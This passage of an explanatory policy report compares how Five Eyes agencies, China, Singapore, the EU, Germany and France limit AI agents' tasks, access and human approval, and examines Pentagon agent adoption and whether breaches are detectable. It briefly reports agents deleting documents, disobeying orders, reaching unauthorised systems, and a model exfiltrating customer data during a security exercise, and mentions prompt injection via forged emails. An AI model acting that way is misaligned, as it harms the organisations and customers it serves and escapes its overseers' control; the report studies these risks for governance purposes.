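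An organisation rates an agent by how much harm an error could do and how likely an error is. Harm depends on the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether someone can reverse its actions. Errors are more likely when the task is more complex, the agent has more freedom, or it reads material from outsiders. The organisation can then lower the risk by removing a tool, restricting the data or adding an approval step.

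Suppose a shipping company has an agent that reads customers' emails and tells them where their containers are. It can only look things up, so a mistake usually wastes some of a customer's time. The company then lets the agent release containers to lorry drivers. The job is still customer service, but a forged email could now lead to the theft of an entire cargo.

Under the Five Eyes advice, the company should probably not give the agent this job, because releasing valuable cargo is hard to call low-risk. The Singaporean framework would let the company keep the agent and require human approval only for the dangerous cases. If the agent handles 200 releases a day and 5% involve a driver the customer has never used before, staff would check ten a day instead of 200. The company would still need another way to catch a thief who impersonates a regular driver.

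IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also recognises that people may approve requests too readily and asks organisations to check whether their oversight works.

In October 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published technical guidance on agents as a draft addendum to its guidelines for securing AI systems. The draft advises system owners to map an agent's workflow, find the points where an attack could do harm and choose controls in proportion to the risk. At the shipping company, text from a customer's email can trigger the release of a container, so a check at that point does more good than equally strict checks on every step.

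Singapore took the same approach to OpenClaw. In May, IMDA used the software as a case study in applying its framework, treating it as something an organisation could deploy responsibly. Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) warned of "serious cybersecurity risks" but also described "real productivity benefits" and referred readers to IMDA's study.

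The weakness of risk-based limits is that a company rates the risk of its own agent and benefits from a low rating. Nobody routinely checks that rating outside regulated sectors such as banking, where the Monetary Authority of Singapore can examine how banks manage AI.

### The EU AI Act and critical infrastructure

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law backed by fines. It does not mention agents, but they easily fit its definition of an AI system, which covers machines that work with "varying levels of autonomy" and whose output can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

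The EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. These include social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their personality or profile, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans certain kinds of manipulation and biometric surveillance. These bans concern what the AI does to people, whether it is an agent or a simpler program, and none of them bars agents from power stations or government networks.

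The EU AI Act classes some AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk, which means they are allowed under certain conditions. A system is high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing or operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, give water pressure monitoring as an example and exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

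A water company's agent that detected a burst main and closed the valves would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that drafted the company's monthly report would not. An agent that ran the pumps every day is harder to classify. The recitals describe a safety component as one that protects the infrastructure but is not necessary for it to function, which would exclude an agent that runs the pumps. But the definition in the Act's articles, as adopted in 2024, also covers any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A recital cannot override an article, so the company would be unwise to rely on the narrower description.

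The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which complicates the treatment of general-purpose agents. If a water company buys an office agent and connects it to its valves, the Act treats the water company as the provider of a high-risk system. The company would have to manage the risks, document the design, keep logs and show that the system is accurate and secure. It could do this assessment itself, whereas the maker of a higher-risk medical device needs an outside body.

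Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large water company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is €6 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits.

### Oversight without approval of every action

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

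The Act does not generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. A water company could let its agent close a valve immediately if a trained operator watched and could reopen it. The oversight required depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so an irreversible action might need approval even though the Act does not list it. The Act explicitly requires approval only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

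An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An operator therefore can't always avoid the rule by saying that its agent only makes recommendations. The regulation allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but that person can usually still ask for a human to review the decision.

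### What the Act leaves out and when it starts

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. An intelligence service could use an agent to sort intercepted messages without following the Act's rules on high-risk AI. If the police later used the same agent in ordinary investigations, the Act would apply to that use. A grid operator could not claim the exemption just because electricity matters to national security, since it runs the grid mainly to supply customers.

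The EU therefore has no common rule for the settings that the American memoranda of 2024 and 2026 cover. Each member state decides for itself, and many of these decisions may be secret.

The high-risk duties have not started either. They were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and lifts. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

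Until December 2027, a water company can therefore let an agent control its valves without breaking the Act's high-risk rules. It still has duties under NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, which requires important operators to manage risks to their networks, control access and report serious incidents. Those duties apply to an agent as they do to any other software, but they include no rule on when a person must approve its actions.

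### Advice from Germany and France

National cyber security agencies partly fill this gap with advice. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned in July 2023 that indirect prompt injection was an intrinsic weakness of language models built into other applications. More than two years later, Britain's NCSC wrote that the problem may never be fully preventable.

In August 2025 the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published joint design principles for systems based on language models, including agents. The principles apply zero trust, under which a system verifies every request, an approach the NSA also recommends for operational technology. The agencies want designers to authenticate, isolate and monitor each component and to restrict its inputs and outputs. They advise against letting such systems run fully autonomously without human oversight.

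ANSSI's own guide to generative AI, from April 2024, sets the firmest limit on tasks by telling organisations to prohibit the automated use of AI for critical actions on their information systems. An agent could suggest a change to a firewall rule, but a person would have to make it or at least authorise it. The guide also advises organisations to limit automatic actions by any AI system that processes data they do not control, such as incoming email. It says staff should not put sensitive data into generative AI tools on the public internet.

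The French rule is similar to the Five Eyes recommendation on high-impact actions but two years older. Both agencies' documents on language models are advice, as are the joint industrial principles that Germany signed. A government department's own security policy might require it to follow them, but a private company does not have to.

### The governments compared

| Government | Tasks closed to agents | Access barred | When a person must approve | Binding? |
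|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies | Advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Advice against broad or unrestricted access | High-impact actions | No |
| China | None by type in the main public texts; OpenClaw reportedly discouraged or banned on state office computers | Phone apps whose developers have not agreed; for OpenClaw, advice against administrator rights and direct links to industrial control networks | Users keep the final decision; advice to confirm deletions, data transfers and changes to settings | Phone rules are; the opinions and published warnings are not by themselves; the internal notices may be |
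| Singapore | None | Advice to give only the access the task needs | High-stakes or irreversible actions | No, though financial supervisors can act on poor risk management |
| European Union | Banned practices such as social scoring, by any AI | No general list | Matches in remote biometric identification; otherwise human oversight of high-risk systems | Yes, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
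| Germany | Advice against full autonomy without oversight | Advice to verify every request | Depends on the risk | The BSI's advice is not |
| France | Advice to prohibit automated critical actions on IT systems | Advice to keep sensitive data out of public AI tools | Critical actions | ANSSI's advice is not |

### Why the answers differ

Legal tradition explains much of the European approach. The EU has long required manufacturers to show that their products are safe for a stated purpose, and the AI Act extends this method to software. It suits a valve controller better than a general-purpose agent, whose purpose can change when a user connects another tool. The Five Eyes agencies wrote as technical advisers, so they could publish a simple limit on tasks without defining "low-risk" precisely enough for a court to enforce.

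China often starts with a broad policy document and lets ministries add standards and licensing rules later, as the industry ministry did for phones within six months. The University of Hong Kong contrasts China's "top-down" approach with Singapore's "bottom-up" framework. The contrast is fair for the 19 uses, which Chinese officials chose centrally, but Singapore's government also wrote its framework centrally. The greater difference is that Singapore lets each organisation decide where agents are worth using.

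Industrial policy gives China a strong reason not to bar agents from whole classes of task. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) links the opinions to a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. The target for 2030 is more than 90%. Xinhua cites a survey in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. If the survey and the target measured the same thing, reaching 70% by the end of 2027 would take a rise of about 30 percentage points in about 18 months, compared with 23 in the previous 18.

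The same policy led to conflicting official messages about OpenClaw. Reuters reports that several local governments in technology and manufacturing centres promoted the software while central regulators warned about it. Local officials had an adoption target to meet, and the regulators were handling complaints. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* describes self-styled "lobster victims" whose agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders.

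China also treats agents as a strategic technology to keep in the country. Its investment regulators blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus in the spring of 2026. A draft export list from October includes autonomous agents among 23 AI-related technologies, according to the Russian technology site CNews, which cites Reuters. Under the draft, foreign customers could still use Chinese AI online, but moving the underlying technology abroad would require permission or be forbidden.

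Industrial policy affected the timing of Europe's rules more than their content. European companies complained about the cost of complying, and the delay gives them more time but keeps critical infrastructure on the high-risk list.

The published Chinese warnings about OpenClaw concern weak settings, malicious plug-ins and excessive permissions rather than its Austrian origin. The Five Eyes agencies worry about the same faults in agents from any country. Distrust of foreign software is still a plausible reason for the reported limits on OpenClaw in Chinese state offices. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that an internal Chinese directive told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027.

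A better test is whether Chinese offices may use domestic agents for similar work. Xinhua reports that neighbourhood officials in Wuhan's Qiaokou district enter residents' complaints into an agent from the Chinese company Baidu. The agent drafts replies and creates and assigns work orders. This is consistent with a preference for Chinese suppliers. But the Baidu agent does a narrower job than software that can control an entire computer, so security alone could also explain the different treatment.

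France is more open about a similar concern. ANSSI's guide recommends that organisations using a public cloud for generative AI prefer providers with SecNumCloud certification, whose requirements include protection against access under non-European laws. The recommendation would make an American cloud service a less attractive host for a French ministry's agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do.

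## Whether the guidance binds anyone and whether it is followed

Most official limits on AI agents are advice, but they become harder to ignore once a customer puts them in a contract or a regulator asks about them. US government contracts already impose some duties on suppliers of agents. Lawyers predict that insurance terms and court rulings will be based on the agencies' guidance, but this mostly hasn't happened yet.

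### Contracts with the government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has a clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that suppliers must give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If a product works in agentic steps, the supplier must provide a summary of the steps it records, including through an audit trail. Suppliers must also report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering them.

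These duties resemble the Five Eyes advice on logs and oversight, but they are narrower. The supplier has to make oversight possible, while the agency that buys the agent decides how to use it. MeriTalk's account includes no rule that limits agents to low-risk tasks or requires a person to approve high-impact actions.

The clause applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A contractor that uses its own agent to schedule repairs at a government building would normally be exempt. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations and can rescind that deviation. GSA plans to follow it with a formal rule.

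The Pentagon is further behind. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires it to create an AI security framework and apply it to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the section sets no deadline for implementing the framework, and compares the framework with CMMC, the Pentagon's cyber security certification scheme for contractors, which took years to finalise. A companion section gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its own AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

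Breaking contract terms can be expensive. Freshfields reports that throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted cyber security requirements in government contracts but had not done enough to meet them. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss. A supplier that promised an audit trail for its agent and did not provide one could face such a case. The joint guidance also advises providing an audit trail, but it sets no penalty for companies that don't.

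### Manuals, regulators, insurers and courts

Government departments have less choice than companies about following technical advice. Australia's protective security policy requires most federal departments to apply the Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual. If the manual included the directorate's May limits on agents' access, those departments would have to apply them or have a senior official accept the risk of not doing so.

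American civilian agencies must apply NIST's catalogue of security controls, which is voluntary for most companies. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of the catalogue for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents.

CISA could act faster by turning its advice into a binding directive for civilian agencies. In early June 2026, its acting director said it was preparing a directive on AI-enabled cyber threats, DiMolfetta reported. The director may have meant BOD 26-04, a directive on software updates issued that month, which sets no limits on AI agents.

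The law firm Mayer Brown writes on Mondaq that the May guidance "may influence emerging regulatory expectations". Financial regulators already expect firms to control their agents, but under their own texts, such as Singapore's AI guidelines, rather than the Five Eyes advice.

Insurers could use the guidance when they decide whom to cover. National Law Review predicts that the October definitions of a control incident and a near-miss will shape insurance questionnaires, contracts and the documents that parties demand in lawsuits. A company's answers to an insurance questionnaire can bind it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company could lose its cover in the same way if it wrongly told its insurer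 that a person approved every high-impact action by its agents.

In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful operator would have done. Hogan Lovells expects American courts to decide this for AI using sources including industry practice, companies' internal policies and voluntary frameworks. If a clinic gave an agent unrestricted access to its records, the agent deleted them, and a patient sued, the patient's lawyer could show the court that six agencies had advised organisations never to grant such access.

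American courts can reject the defence that other clinics did the same. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most owners did not supply radios. The guidance would still be only one piece of evidence. A judge might find it too general, or conclude that the clinic would have lost the records even if it had followed the advice.

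### What inventories and audits reveal

The most detailed evidence of practice comes from the inventories of AI uses that American civilian agencies must publish. The inventories cover all kinds of AI, not just agents, and they measure compliance with the White House's rules for civilian AI rather than with the Five Eyes guidance. They still show how agencies behave when a rule is binding.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on agencies' AI inventories for 2023 to 2025 and on interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Agencies must provide information on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for each high-impact use. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information.

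A missing entry does not prove that the agency skipped the test, because agencies report the inventories themselves and some offices were unsure how much detail to give. But an outsider can't tell whether the agency ran the test without recording it or never ran it.

The rules changed between the two latest inventories. The Biden administration had required extra safeguards if AI would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The Trump administration requires them only if the AI's output is "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings could match 207 of the uses that agencies had placed in the class requiring extra safeguards in 2024 with entries in the later inventory. Agencies kept 175 of them in that class and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. More than half of the downgrades relied on the new wording.

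Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Several agencies also changed their inventories around an April 2026 deadline for bringing high-impact uses into compliance or stopping them. Some added detail, and others removed the high-impact label.

Hiring shows how much the wording matters. In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not belong in the stricter class, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Suppose a program ranks 500 applicants and an official reads the top 20 applications before choosing one. The official makes the final decision, but the program has in effect rejected the other 480 people. An agency could describe the program's ranking as the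 principal basis for those rejections or as mere support.

Watchdogs have found weaknesses in how agencies manage AI. The Small Business Administration's inspector general said in September that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Government Accountability Office's October audit of ten Pentagon projects also found uncertainty about requirements and monitoring. Neither audit tested whether agents had the narrow access that the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

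A 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals with security responsibilities reported that 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, such as reaching systems they had no authority to use, and that only 44% had policies for securing agents. SailPoint, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what counts as an agent. The survey came before the joint guidance, so it cannot show whether companies have followed it.

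### Agents at the Pentagon

In a September 2025 review, the GAO (2025) described AI agents as limited to specific purposes such as software development. By the following spring, the Pentagon was letting all three million of its staff build agents with a tool called Agent Designer, and told them they would need "absolutely no coding experience" (Department of War, *Launch of Agent Designer*). The tool uses Google's Gemini model and runs on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI.

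Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). By mid-April they had used these agents 1.1 million times, or about 11 sessions per agent. The official put current use at 180,000 sessions a week. The total implies an average of at least 220,000 a week, so use may already have fallen as people finished experimenting.

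Later counts are higher but less certain. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page from Defense One, claims more than half a million custom agents. Many may be closer to chatbots with saved instructions than to agents that act through tools, and the Pentagon itself called them "custom AI assistants" in its launch notice.

Popular agents draft reports on lessons learned, or estimates of what an operation will require. Others describe images or analyse financial data. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. If review took five minutes a session, 180,000 sessions a week would require 15,000 hours, the work of about 375 full-time staff. That is manageable when spread across three million people, although the figures do not measure how carefully anyone reads the drafts.

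Some agents support work closer to operations. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another cut the time for a type of incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The head of the Pentagon task force that built the agents supplied these figures without giving error rates.

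### Do these uses fit the low-risk limit?

The Five Eyes agencies recommend low-risk uses, and drafting a report for a person to check probably qualifies. Their limit to non-sensitive tasks is harder to meet because GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security level that allows controlled unclassified information. The government must protect this information even though it is not secret, and it includes some maintenance records and personal data. Fortune (2026) describes this information as sensitive and reports that staff may also use it with ChatGPT and Grok on the platform.

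The Pentagon's launch notice suggests that analysts use agents to turn controlled images into memos. That use appears to exceed the non-sensitive limit, even if the task is simple and the network is secure. The agencies do not define "sensitive", but the joint guidance warns about access to sensitive data in ordinary companies, which have no classified information. It would therefore be hard for the Pentagon to argue that the word means "classified" in a military setting.

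Harmless records can also become sensitive when an agent combines them. Garrett Lee of Broadcom gave the example of an AI system that reads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, then predicts which units will be least ready for action, an assessment that no single document contains. Broadcom sells security products, but the problem does not depend on them.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-2026 that it was also looking at moving GenAI.mil to higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Agents on those networks would be outside the non-sensitive limit under any interpretation. The Wall Street Journal has reported that the military used Claude to help with its attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but the public accounts do not establish whether Claude worked as an agent or only answered questions.

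Civilian departments also use AI for sensitive work. According to GovExec (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs lists 215 high-impact uses. One is a product that detects unusual behaviour and has "w/ Automated Enforcement" in its name. This suggests that it can restrict a device without waiting for a person, although it may be conventional machine learning rather than an agent.

Officials disagree about whether humans should approve agents' actions. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, who said the government no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. He would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges, a strong risk framework and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop and compared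 careless use of AI to giving a child a gun. Rojas would keep the Five Eyes advice on access but relax the advice on approval, so his department would depend more on setting permissions correctly.

### Orders to move fast and advice to go slowly

In May 2026, the NSA and its partners advised organisations to expand agents' work in stages. A month later, the president ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already required staff to use GenAI.mil and had set up a task force to speed adoption.

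An officer who builds an agent on GenAI.mil arguably faces conflicting instructions. Both the joint guidance and the order apply, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the guidance is addressed to governments as well as companies. Only the order is binding, so an officer short of time has a good reason to follow it first.

Staff cuts add to the pressure. A Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) linked the spread of agents to a "workforce constraint" after the department lost many good people. Agents can do some of the work of those who left, but the department has fewer people to check them. The Pentagon is also piloting agents in the process that authorises new software, where Stanley expects them to do many compliance tasks. If one agent writes the security evidence for another, a hurried reviewer may approve the second agent without examining it or the evidence.

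Defenders of fast adoption argue that the two instructions address different systems and risks. The joint guidance has to suit a small business that connects an agent to its email, bank account and the open internet. GenAI.mil has a formal authorisation to operate, and its agents work inside a controlled network. The unnamed official told Breaking Defense that this framework "defines clear operational boundaries".

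Military leaders also have to consider the danger of falling behind adversaries who could attack with better agents. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, called adoption a race and said the military could not take five to ten years to introduce something new. A cyber agency advising a water company does not have to weigh this danger, because water companies are not military rivals.

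This defence works well for an agent that drafts reports on a controlled network, but less well for one that can change a system or pass instructions to other agents. Authorisation at Impact Level 5 is evidence that a platform protects data, but does not establish that each of 103,000 agents will do what its author intended. A controlled network also keeps out fewer attacks than it seems to, because an agent may read a document from outside. The Pentagon's AI office says its test team evaluates the safety and reliability of AI workflows, but it has not publicly explained how it tests agents that staff can build in an afternoon.

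The instructions are compatible if the Pentagon adopts drafting tools quickly and agents with more access slowly. However, the June memorandum sets deadlines for buying models but not for completing a trial period before an agent gets more access. A commander who wants to show progress can count users and agents much more easily than avoided errors.

### Could an outsider detect a breach?

Even a binding limit has little effect if nobody outside the organisation can tell when it has been broken. The table shows whether outsiders could detect a breach of each of the main limits.

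| Limit | Status | Who might detect a breach | Would they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Five Eyes advice | Auditors | Only in clear cases, because the terms have no threshold |
| No broad access | Five Eyes advice | Auditors who can read the agent's permissions | Yes with access to them; otherwise usually after harm |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Five Eyes advice | Customers with an audit trail | Partly; a log can record a click but not careful thought |
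| No language models in industrial safety decisions | Advice from nine agencies | Safety inspectors | Often only after an accident |
| Licensed people at reactor controls | Binding US rule | Inspectors based at the plant | Very likely |
| No phone agents in apps without the developer's consent | Binding Chinese rule | App developers and official testers | Often |
| No social scoring | EU law | Regulators and people affected | Only if they learn that AI was involved |
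| No unlawful surveillance with AI | US law and presidential order | Courts, inspectors general and congressional committees | Sometimes; the people watched rarely would |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Binding Pentagon directive | Congress and its auditors | Only with access to classified files |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Mostly political promises | No outside inspectors | No |

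The two limits that outsiders can check most easily are specific, and someone is in a position to monitor each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating power reactor, and they can see who is at the controls. An app developer can check its own records for unusual requests from a phone agent, and has a commercial reason to complain.

A company that breaks the Five Eyes limit on access may never attract attention, because its agent could hold the password to every file for years without misusing it. Even a serious failure can go unnoticed. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, describes a model that broke into a real company during a security exercise and took several hundred rows of customer data. Neither the company nor the laboratory running the test noticed until three months later. The GSA clause would not have helped during those months, because its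 72-hour period begins when the supplier discovers the incident.

Government records also have gaps. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that the public inventories exclude the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and non-public national security uses at other departments. In August, the National Archives advised that officials need not keep records of AI they use for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). That is sensible for a tool that rewords a private note, but if an official treats an agent's advice on a decision as a convenience, an auditor would later find no record of it.

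For classified uses, the public depends on people with clearance, such as inspectors general and members of the congressional intelligence committees, to check whether agencies follow the guidance. They can demand documents that a journalist cannot get, but they need to know what to ask for. Congress also relies partly on the Pentagon's reports about itself, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to produce them. A legislator who suspects that an agent exceeded its limits could therefore receive an account that another AI system drafted, and would need the original logs to check it.
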